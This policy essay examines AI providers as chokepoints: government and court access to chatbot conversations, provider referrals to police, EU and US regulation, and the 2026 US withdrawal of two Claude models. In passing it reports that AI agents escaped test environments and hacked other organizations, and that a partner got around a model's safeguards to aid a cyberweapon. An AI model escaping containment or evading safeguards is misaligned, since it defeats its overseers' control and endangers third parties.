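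So far few companies have left the large AI providers. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* roughly estimates the use of open models from payments to model-serving platforms, which rent out access to hundreds of models. In June 2026, 5.8% of businesses that pay for AI used such a platform, up from 4.5% in January. Of those, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so nearly all were adding a supplier rather than switching. Platform users were also heavier users of AI, spending a median of $248 per employee that month, compared with $10.59 for all businesses that pay for AI.

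This measure could overstate or understate the use of open models. The platforms also offer closed models, so some of these customers may not use open ones. But a company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines pays no platform, so it doesn't appear in the figures.

The possibility that customers will leave might restrain providers even if few do. The average price businesses pay for AI models fell 41% between March and early autumn 2026, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices. But Ramp doesn't attribute the drop to open models, and notes that businesses have also been switching to the same companies' cheaper models. There is even less evidence that competition has given customers better terms for checks.

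It is also unclear how independent open models would make their users. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, argues that large companies release models partly for strategic reasons, as they compete for technological leadership. Other firms can learn from these models and build on them, but Foster thinks the leading companies may keep some control over how the industry develops. A license can also restrict how people use a downloaded model. All 30 developers in Klyman's study had use restrictions, including the 12 that released their main models openly. But a developer can't easily enforce its restrictions when it never sees users' requests.

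Many companies that choose an open model will rent it from a platform because they don't want to buy the necessary chips. The platform can then watch or stop their requests too. But a customer can rent the same open model from a competing platform, or eventually run it itself, without asking the developer. Several cloud companies also sell access to Claude, but only as long as Anthropic agrees.

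## What user data can governments and courts get from model providers?

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes two ways that states exploit a company at the hub of a network. A state can collect information from the traffic that passes through the hub, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, or cut an adversary off from the hub, which it calls the chokepoint effect. A police demand for someone's chatbot conversations is a small example of the panopticon effect.

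Farrell and Newman's best example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company, and that investigators should ask the banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury decided it could subpoena the data. SWIFT could not easily refuse because it kept a second copy of its records in Virginia, and it secretly supplied data for years. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, also made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

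On this theory, a state can exploit a hub only if it has legal or physical control over the hub and domestic laws that let it use that control. The United States has that control over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Model providers are easier to avoid than SWIFT, since many businesses already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. But switching between those two doesn't protect a customer from American investigators, who can send the same order to either.

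### Subpoenas, warrants and emergencies

What investigators can get depends on the kind of demand they make. Under the policy that OpenAI (2026) applies to American authorities, there are four main kinds:

- A subpoena, which prosecutors can often issue without a judge, is enough for account information such as a name, email address or payment history.
- A search warrant, for which a judge must find probable cause, is necessary for prompts, responses and uploaded files.
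- An emergency request needs no court order, but the officer has to explain why there is no time to get one. OpenAI decides whether to disclose data to prevent a death or serious injury.
- A preservation request makes OpenAI keep data for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency asks, while investigators seek an order. It doesn't give them the data.

OpenAI promises to notify users before disclosing their data, unless the law forbids notice or the circumstances are exceptional, such as an emergency in which notice would be dangerous. Anthropic makes a similar promise.

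Private litigants can also request user data. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas that come through California courts, but may object if a lawyer hasn't first tried to get the conversations from the opposing party. That party will often have to hand them over. The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) describes a ruling that attorney-client privilege didn't protect a defendant's conversations with Claude, because Claude is not a lawyer. An employee who asks a chatbot about a legal problem before calling the bank's lawyers may therefore create evidence for the other side.

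OpenAI's Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Except in an emergency, it requires Irish police to have an order authorized by a judge before it discloses any user data. A French detective investigating a French user generally has to go through the Irish authorities, although OpenAI says it may answer foreign orders directly in some cases. An EU regulation adopted in 2023 was due to simplify this from August 2026 by letting authorities in one member state send orders directly to a provider in another.

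### Does the law require a warrant?

OpenAI's policy is to require a warrant for users' conversations, but American courts haven't settled whether the law requires one.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies that transmit or store electronic communications may disclose. Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and the model's responses are "contents", the category the Act protects most, and that investigators therefore need a warrant to get them. Congress wrote the Act for services such as email, in which one person writes to another, and no person receives a prompt the way someone receives an email. But for more than 20 years, courts have treated the exchange between a web browser and a website's server as an electronic communication, and they have treated search queries as contents.

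Federal investigators have so far acted as if Pfefferkorn were right. When a Homeland Security agent in Maine sought user data from OpenAI in 2025, he applied for a warrant and cited the Act. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Pfefferkorn admits that the agent in Maine may simply have reused his usual template. An agency may also get a warrant to be safe, without accepting that it needs one. xAI's policy leaves open whether a subpoena would be enough.

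The other source of protection is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which usually requires a warrant for a search. But under the third-party doctrine, people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a customer's bank records in 1976, but in 2018 refused to apply it to 127 days of a suspect's phone location records. As of May 2026, federal courts did not appear to have decided whether the doctrine applies to chatbot histories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

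The Supreme Court strengthened the case for protection on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery at a credit union had made Google identify phones near the building at the time. As NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains, the Court held six to three that this was a search, even though it covered only about two hours of one man's movements and he had agreed to let Google record them. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result for different reasons, compared the records to an electronic diary that Google held for its owner.

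A chatbot conversation resembles a diary much more than location data does. A court that let police read one without a warrant would have to explain why two hours of someone's location deserve more privacy than their questions about an illness. But *Chatrie* was about location data, and lower courts may read it narrowly. According to Fallon, Pennsylvania's highest court had earlier held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their Google searches, which closely resemble prompts.

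### Searching for a prompt instead of a person

In a child exploitation case, investigators in Maine got a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the user who had asked ChatGPT in April 2025 what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. They didn't know their suspect's name, but he had told an undercover agent about his ChatGPT conversations, including that question.

This request was narrow because few people had probably asked that question. The same method could produce a list of everyone who asked about abortion pills or how to hide money from a spouse. Under OpenAI's policy, a demand must identify the accounts "unambiguously", which should rule out such lists, but a company can change its policy. *Chatrie* didn't settle whether a warrant can be valid if it starts with data and uses it to find a suspect.

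Demands for user data can grow quickly once a company starts complying. Pfefferkorn writes that after Google began complying with warrants for location data on everyone near a crime scene, these warrants grew to more than a quarter of all those it received in the United States. Google eventually moved location histories onto users' devices, so it no longer had the data to hand over.

### How often governments ask

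Government requests to OpenAI have grown very fast from a low base. OpenAI reported 37 for the first half of 2024, 71 for the second half of that year, and 309 for the second half of 2025. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 for the first half of 2026.

| Period | Account information | Content | Emergency | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 | 37 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
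| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

That is a 21-fold increase in two years. ChatGPT's user base grew far less over the same period, so investigators have probably learned to look for chatbot records.

OpenAI discloses data about very few of its hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed content from 84 accounts. It provided data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content, 146 of the 224 requests for account information and one of the ten emergency requests. OpenAI doesn't say in its report why it provided no data for the others. It may have rejected bad requests or been unable to find the accounts.

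Anthropic gets far fewer requests. It received one in the second half of 2024 and none in the first half of 2025. In the second half of 2025, it received 20 requests for account information and answered 7. It also received two requests for content, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both. Agencies also asked it to preserve data from 29 accounts. As of its 23 July 2026 update, Anthropic's transparency page had no report on government requests for the first half of that year.

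These totals exclude national security demands, which American law lets companies report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported receiving between 0 and 249 of them in the second half of 2025, and the top of that range is more than three times the number of ordinary content requests. The totals also exclude conversations that police read on a suspect's own phone. The Congressional Research Service describes a vandalism case in which the suspect gave officers his passcode and they found he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields.

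### The New York Times case

By far the largest known disclosure of chatbot conversations came from a copyright lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles, and they wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced those articles. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would normally have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September.

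In December 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to give 20 million conversations to the publishers' lawyers. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) reports that the demand grew by another 108 million within three months. Nearly all the conversations belong to people uninvolved in the lawsuit.

The contrast with the 84 accounts overstates the danger somewhat. The publishers' lawyers are looking for copied articles, while police who ask for a conversation usually want to prosecute the person who typed it. OpenAI has also de-identified the logs by removing names and similar details. But someone who told ChatGPT about her illness, her employer and her town may still be recognizable, and she had little chance to object.

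OpenAI said the preservation order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with a zero data retention agreement. If a bank had one of those plans, the order would still have covered work its employees did on personal accounts.

### When the provider calls the police

Providers also report users without being asked. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended the account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, over content that suggested possible violence. OpenAI considered telling the police but decided that the user had no credible plan, according to iwirednews' *OpenAI says it will change ChatGPT safety protocols* (2026). In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting that left nine people dead, including the shooter. OpenAI then announced changes to how it works with the police.

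OpenAI now refers conversations to police much more often than police request content from it. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company contacted authorities more than 200 times from July to September, while it received 146 content requests in the previous six months. Under a policy published in April, OpenAI refers conversations that indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user doesn't name a target, a weapon and a time. Software flags the conversations and trained staff review them.

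Anthropic has also reported a user to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who allegedly told Claude about a plan to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee judged the threat credible, and the company told the police, who arrested her. She said she had been using Claude like a diary.

It is hard to judge whether these referrals do more good than harm. OpenAI says they are disrupting violent plots, but it hasn't published how many led to charges or how many people it reported by mistake. One of its examples is a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over the farmer's prompts without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early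 2027, but hasn't committed to including error rates.

Judging whether OpenAI made a bad decision in June 2025 requires knowing how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone, though Tumbler Ridge seems to support a much lower threshold for reporting users to police. Suspension alone can't be the test for reporting, because Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day, and presumably very few of those bans had anything to do with violence.

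The formula for copyright hosts also helps here. Suppose a needless police visit does $10,000 of harm, a missed attack does $50 million, and a visit always prevents the attack. A provider minimizing total harm would report to the police anyone with more than about a one in 5,000 chance of attacking. If only one visit in ten prevents an attack, the threshold rises to about one in 500. These figures are invented, but with any plausible figures, most of the people such a provider reports will be innocent.

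That might be acceptable if the police knock on the door and ask a few questions. It is much worse if they arrive armed, as Christakis says they did in Strasbourg after one such referral, or if they get so many reports that they stop taking them seriously. Providers also have a reason to report too much, since a company that fails to report a shooter will be in the news for months, while few people hear about an unnecessary police visit.

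Legislators could set the threshold for reporting instead, as they have for child sexual abuse material. American law requires online services to report such material when they find it, and OpenAI filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. The law requires less for other dangers. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI suspended users who asked how to make biological weapons and poisons, but that it didn't notify authorities and wasn't legally required to. A reporting duty would be harder to write for violence because software can match known images far more reliably than it can distinguish threats from fiction.

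### Who could receive an order for the bank's conversation?

A checkpoint can create more copies of a conversation for police to request, though it gives them no new legal power over the bank. Suppose detectives suspect that the employee who handled the overdraft complaint is stealing customer data. They want the conversation in which the agent loaded forty customers' records and tried to email those records.

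| Who could receive the order | What they might have |
|---|---|
| The employee | The conversation on a laptop or phone |
| The bank | Any conversations it has downloaded from Anthropic, its database logs and its email |
| Anthropic | The stored conversation and a log entry for the denial |
| The security vendor | Six messages, one for each check, with the verdicts |
| Microsoft, if it hosts the bank's email | The customer's complaint |
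| A cloud company, if the bank stores its conversations there | A copy that may be unreadable without the bank's encryption keys |
| The customer who complained | Her own email |

The vendor is new to this list. The last two messages it received both contained the forty records, so the check that stopped the bank from sending those records to a stranger also sent them to another company. If the vendor archives its messages, detectives could ask for them, but the account would be incomplete because the vendor usually doesn't receive Claude's final answer. The farmer's lawyer in Brazil made a similar complaint about OpenAI.

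The rules depend on who holds the conversation. Anthropic would probably insist on a warrant. Prosecutors can normally get the bank's copy with a subpoena, because it is one of the bank's own business records. It is less clear what the vendor could insist on, because courts would have to decide whether the Stored Communications Act covers a company that inspects messages for somebody else. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a panel that warned that a court might find a weaker expectation of privacy where many companies can see a conversation, as with layers of agents and plug-ins. The same argument could apply to a security vendor.

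Anthropic tells agencies to address their requests directly to the customer where possible, which is very close to what SWIFT told investigators in 1992. The US Justice Department has given prosecutors similar advice about companies' cloud data since 2017. But the advice has exceptions, and prosecutors who suspect the customer itself would have a good reason to avoid warning it. SWIFT's argument failed partly because it kept a copy of the data where US authorities could obtain it. Anthropic's argument will be much stronger when it has no copy.

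Under zero data retention, or arrangements such as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards that keep conversations in the customer's own storage, an order to Anthropic for past conversations would produce little, and the detectives would have to go to the bank. The bank benefits because nobody can take its records from Anthropic without its knowledge, and its lawyers can fight a demand that is too broad. Its employees may be worse off, because a subpoena is easier to get than a warrant and the bank may not want to protect someone it suspects of stealing.

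A vendor's archive can undo much of this. If a German bank keeps its conversations in Frankfurt but hires an American security vendor that stores every message, American prosecutors can ask the vendor for them instead. A vendor with hundreds of customers could also receive a demand like the one in Maine, covering every user at any of those companies who typed a particular phrase. That gives the bank another reason to limit what the vendor may store.

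Zero data retention also doesn't prevent the collection of future conversations, because the model still has to process each prompt. American judges can already authorize wiretaps, which collect communications as they happen. The warrant in Maine covered only stored records. But a provider that offers inference hooks already sends whole conversations to an outside address within seconds, so it would have trouble arguing that live copying is impractical.

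Conversations are better protected when the provider can't read them at all. In May 2026 Meta launched a mode for its AI assistant in WhatsApp that, according to Christakis, processes conversations inside hardware that Meta can't see into. Police and copyright lawyers can't get these conversations from Meta, but Meta also can't notice that a user is planning a shooting. A bank that wanted both this protection and a security check would have to run the check inside the same sealed hardware, because sending the conversation to an outside vendor would create another readable copy.

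## Can governments use model providers to block or control AI use?

A government that can get conversations from a model provider may also want to stop some of them from happening. It has four main ways to do this through providers:

- It can pass laws that give providers duties toward every user.
- It can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.
- It can demand to inspect models, usually before release.
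- It can use its position as a large customer to set terms.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives model providers and deployers different duties. A company that sells a general-purpose model, such as Anthropic, must document the model, give technical information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is powerful enough to fall in this category.

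Deployers' duties under the AI Act depend on how they use AI. The Act treats deciding who gets a loan as high-risk, so if the bank uses an AI system for that, it must follow the supplier's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties start later than the model providers' did. An agent that answers complaints about overdraft fees probably isn't high-risk, so the Act requires much less of the bank, although GDPR still protects the forty customers' records.

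Model providers have had their duties since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that maintains a guide to the Act, lists the powers the Commission gained on 2 August 2026. It can now:

- demand documents and other information from a provider;
- require access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so;
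- require a provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

None of these duties requires a provider to enforce a deployer's rules. But if the Commission told a provider to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, the provider might well filter every request, and no customer could then use the model without that filter.

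The Commission may soon use its new powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organizations. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

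Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a legal analysis that concludes the Act does cover systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions. If the exemption applies to the tests, the Commission could still act against a dangerous model that is on sale, but it might have no power over how the company tests the next one.

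### Chatbot laws in twelve American states

American states have gone further in telling providers what their products must do during a conversation. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve laws on companion chatbots. Most of the laws cover bots that act like people and keep up a relationship with the user. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Five of the twelve states are among those where similar, industry-friendly bills appeared in March.

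All twelve laws require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI system. All twelve also require a procedure for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and referring that user to a crisis service. Ten add protections for minors, such as blocking sexual content or giving parents control over screen time.

Unlike with inference hooks, legislators write these rules, and the provider has to build the software that decides each case and acts on it. A mistaken referral to a crisis line takes a few seconds of the user's time, so the provider can make its detector very sensitive without doing much harm. Colorado and Georgia also require commercially reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, and a wrong estimate is more harmful than a mistaken referral because it can expose a child to sexual content or restrict an adult.

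Connecticut's law is stricter, which could backfire. Most of the states require reasonable measures to protect minors, but Connecticut forbids offering them a companion bot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. No provider can be certain that a language model is incapable of such interactions. Because a provider is liable for violations but loses little by turning a teenager away, its safest response may be to refuse all minors, much as websites worried about copyright liability remove files that are probably lawful.

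Except for Hawaii's, all these laws exempt chatbots that serve business purposes, so they mostly don't affect the bank's agent.

### The withdrawal of two Claude models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and the White House began work on an order about such models. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House cancelled the signing ceremony on 21 May with about three hours' notice. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had called the president to pass on worries that a voluntary review could become a licensing system.

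On 2 June President Trump signed a milder version, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days, rather than the draft's 90, before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order states that this part does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

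Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. In it, the department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic employees and people living in the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic cut off everyone. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Willison (2026), a developer, was running a program that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m.

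Anthropic could stop any request, but it couldn't tell which ones the order covered. Itch.io had responded similarly to this kind of problem a year earlier, when it hid all its adult games because it couldn't tell which ones broke the payment firms' rules.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the two sides' conflicting accounts of what prompted the letter. Sacks said that a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the demonstration. However, the government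 reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is hard to reconcile with the danger Sacks described.

Commerce dropped the restriction on 30 June. Its letter to Anthropic said that a licence was "no longer required" (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a "fragile truce".

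By then the government had also affected the release of a competitor's model. OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. In Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

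### What customers lost

Anthropic's customers had no warning. 9to5Mac reported that open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, while new sessions ran on the user's default model or Opus 4.8, an older Claude model. On the Claude Platform, requests to Fable 5 failed until someone changed the software to use a different model.

If the bank had built a customer-service agent on Fable 5, its engineers would have had to switch models on a Friday night. Changing the model's name in the code takes a minute, but an older model may misuse a tool or misread an instruction that Fable handled well, so the bank would also have had to repeat its tests. There seem to be no public figures on what the interruption cost.

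A contract with a second provider would have helped, and many businesses already have one. But within two weeks the newest OpenAI model was also unavailable to most customers at the government's request. Customers whose software could run on an older model probably had the least trouble.

The episode also gave companies a new compliance problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check AI users' nationality. A bank with foreign staff might have to keep some of them off a model their colleagues use.

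### Is using a model an export?

The US Commerce Department relied on export-control law, which lets it send a company a confidential letter imposing an immediate licence requirement. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Under the same rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country.

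Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that export rules don't fit a chatbot very well. A user gets answers to prompts but never receives the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't count as receiving it. The department could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a practice Anthropic has complained about. But the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished form of a program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can work backward from it to the original code.

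Rozenshtein finds the government's legal theory at least plausible, because some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might be controlled technology. That argument would support blocking those answers, but it doesn't alone justify cutting off all foreigners, including those who want help with ordinary tasks like spreadsheets. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

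A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew it. Withdrawing an order can end a lawsuit before a judge decides whether the order was legal, so Commerce may be able to use the same legal theory again.

### Is this a licensing system?

The United States has no licensing system for AI models in the ordinary sense, where a company applies for permission, an agency judges the application by known criteria, and the company can appeal. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* described the June order as even gentler than the earlier draft. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interpreted the order as ruling out an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration.

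Those are fair readings of the order's text, but critics think the government's later actions matter more. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that often opposes President Trump, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that after Commerce withdrew Anthropic's models, OpenAI could hardly treat a request to limit GPT-5.6 as voluntary. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which is friendlier to the technology industry, also calls the result involuntary preapproval. Even the International Center for Law & Economics, which praised the order the day it came out, warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that it could become a "de facto gatekeeping regime".

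The critics are mostly right about GPT-5.6. OpenAI acted as if it needed permission, delaying a planned release when officials asked and going ahead when they agreed. The withdrawal of Fable 5 was more like a product recall, since the model was already on sale. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the withdrawal "the worst version" of licensing, because the government acted after customers had come to depend on the model and without published thresholds for danger.

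How the system works now is less clear. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, is suing to get information about the framework. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers.

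### Inspecting models

The US government was already testing models before the June order. Since 2024 the Commerce Department's testing office, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined by May 2026, and the center had completed more than 40 assessments. A week after the president signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to temporarily stop publishing its results.

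Members of Congress have made three major proposals that would give inspection a legal basis. None had passed as of 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | Status |
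|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for developers | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that would openly create the licensing system the June order disclaims. The SAFE AI Act would probably give inspectors the most information, because people working inside a company can notice problems that a pre-release test would miss. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and the most capable models on sale by then probably do not exist yet.

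A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

A government can inspect a model to learn what it can do, but the inspection won't show what the bank does with it. An inspector who finds that a model can write malicious software still can't tell which customers are asking it to do so. The government would have to see the traffic to find out, or have a provider monitor it on the government's behalf.

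### The Pentagon as a customer

Early in 2026 the US Defense Department tried to use its position as a customer to make Anthropic lift restrictions on Claude. Anthropic sold the model to the military but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Its officials argued that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military does its job, since Congress and the courts already set the limits. Anthropic replied that current models aren't reliable enough to control weapons alone, and that the law doesn't yet account for how much surveillance AI makes possible.

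The talks failed in late February. The government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". A day later, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work. Anthropic went to court. Tillipman (2026) reports in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that by June a judge had temporarily blocked both the label and the ban, but the litigation continued. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited the restriction as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out "forever".

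There is a good case that the Pentagon should be free to buy from another supplier, because a general can't easily plan to use a product whose maker may object to the plan. But the supply-chain label goes well beyond choosing another supplier, because it can stop defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Rozenshtein calls the label legally dubious.

Tillipman argues that purchasing could turn the voluntary review of models into a requirement without a new law. An agency could give a higher score to bidders whose models have been through the review, and later make the review a condition of bidding. Something similar happened with cloud security, where guidelines from 2011 became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government, and Congress later wrote the program into law.

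These terms can reach companies that never deal with the government. The Energy Department already has a contract clause on "unbiased" AI that applies to subcontractors at every level. If the bank handled payments for one of the department's contractors, it might have to accept that clause and then ask Anthropic to meet it. Mastercard's rule reached game stores in a similar way, through banks and payment processors. This is still only Tillipman's prediction for the review of frontier models.

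### Which rules work while a model runs?

Ansari rates twenty ways to govern AI models while people use them. The seven that enforce rules include output filters, limits on what agents may do, restrictions on where a model runs, and off switches. Major providers already sell the basic technology for all seven.

They work much less well against people who try to get around them. Ansari considers twelve kinds of adversary, from an ordinary user to a government that runs a model on its own servers. The seven methods are adequate in 15 of the 57 pairings of method and adversary that make sense. None of the twenty methods is adequate against a highly skilled government that runs the model itself. Ansari made most of these ratings alone, though a second person rated seven of the twenty methods and agreed on five. The evidence dates from May 2026, before Anthropic launched inference hooks.

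A regulator would also have trouble confirming that a provider applied a rule to every request. Ansari estimates that providers could offer hardware attestation for their models in two to three years, and that mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer are five to ten years away. Until then, the regulator, much like the bank, has to rely on the provider's logs, outside audits and its own test requests.

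Rules work best when the provider can apply them using only the conversation. Software can easily tell users that they are talking to a machine, or block a message containing a card number. It is worse at applying rules that depend on facts outside the conversation, such as the user's age, nationality or reason for asking. The Commerce Department's order failed because it depended on nationality. Providers can restrict where a model runs, but that doesn't separate Americans from foreigners, since a French citizen may be working in Chicago.

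A government order to a provider cannot affect copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no company like Anthropic or OpenAI to give orders to. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer call these countries deployer states in *Global AI Governance* and argue that they can still regulate the local businesses that use AI. Those businesses have offices and bank accounts in the country, and most are too small to resist the regulator or hire away its best staff. For risks that only the developer can reduce, Hacker and colleagues recommend that deployer states work together on international technical standards, because few countries can enforce their own laws abroad.

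Provider-hosted checkpoints could make this strategy more effective. Kenya's central bank, for example, could require every bank it supervises to turn on inference hooks, set them to fail closed, and block messages that contain other customers' data. Anthropic's servers would then apply a Kenyan rule even though the regulator had never given Anthropic an order. The rule would cover only the products that support hooks, and Anthropic could change which products those are at any time.

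A repressive government could use the same method to make local companies block any mention of a protest. Because Anthropic carries out verdicts without reviewing them, it might enforce the censorship without recognizing it. If Anthropic found out, it could refuse to serve customers in that country, but it designed the product to let customers enforce rules Anthropic knows nothing about.

Regulating deployers also doesn't keep a model available. In June, a Kenyan bank that depended on Fable 5 lost access to it because of a decision in Washington, and no Kenyan regulator could have restored it. Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the US government shaped the release of two of the most powerful models within weeks of the June order. This influence gives other countries a reason to want downloadable models or their own developer, even if the models are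 weaker.

### Notice, court review and published orders

Anthropic, which had to withdraw two of its models, doesn't oppose giving the government power to block unsafe ones. It wants Congress to create a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress also accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but it wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

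In June, advance notice would have helped customers most. The letter took effect immediately, so nobody could prepare. Even two or three days would have given the bank time to test another model and Anthropic time to tell Commerce that it couldn't sort users by nationality. The government will sometimes have a good reason to skip notice, for example if attackers are already using a model to break into hospitals. In such cases, the order could take effect immediately but expire after a week or two unless a judge agrees to extend it.

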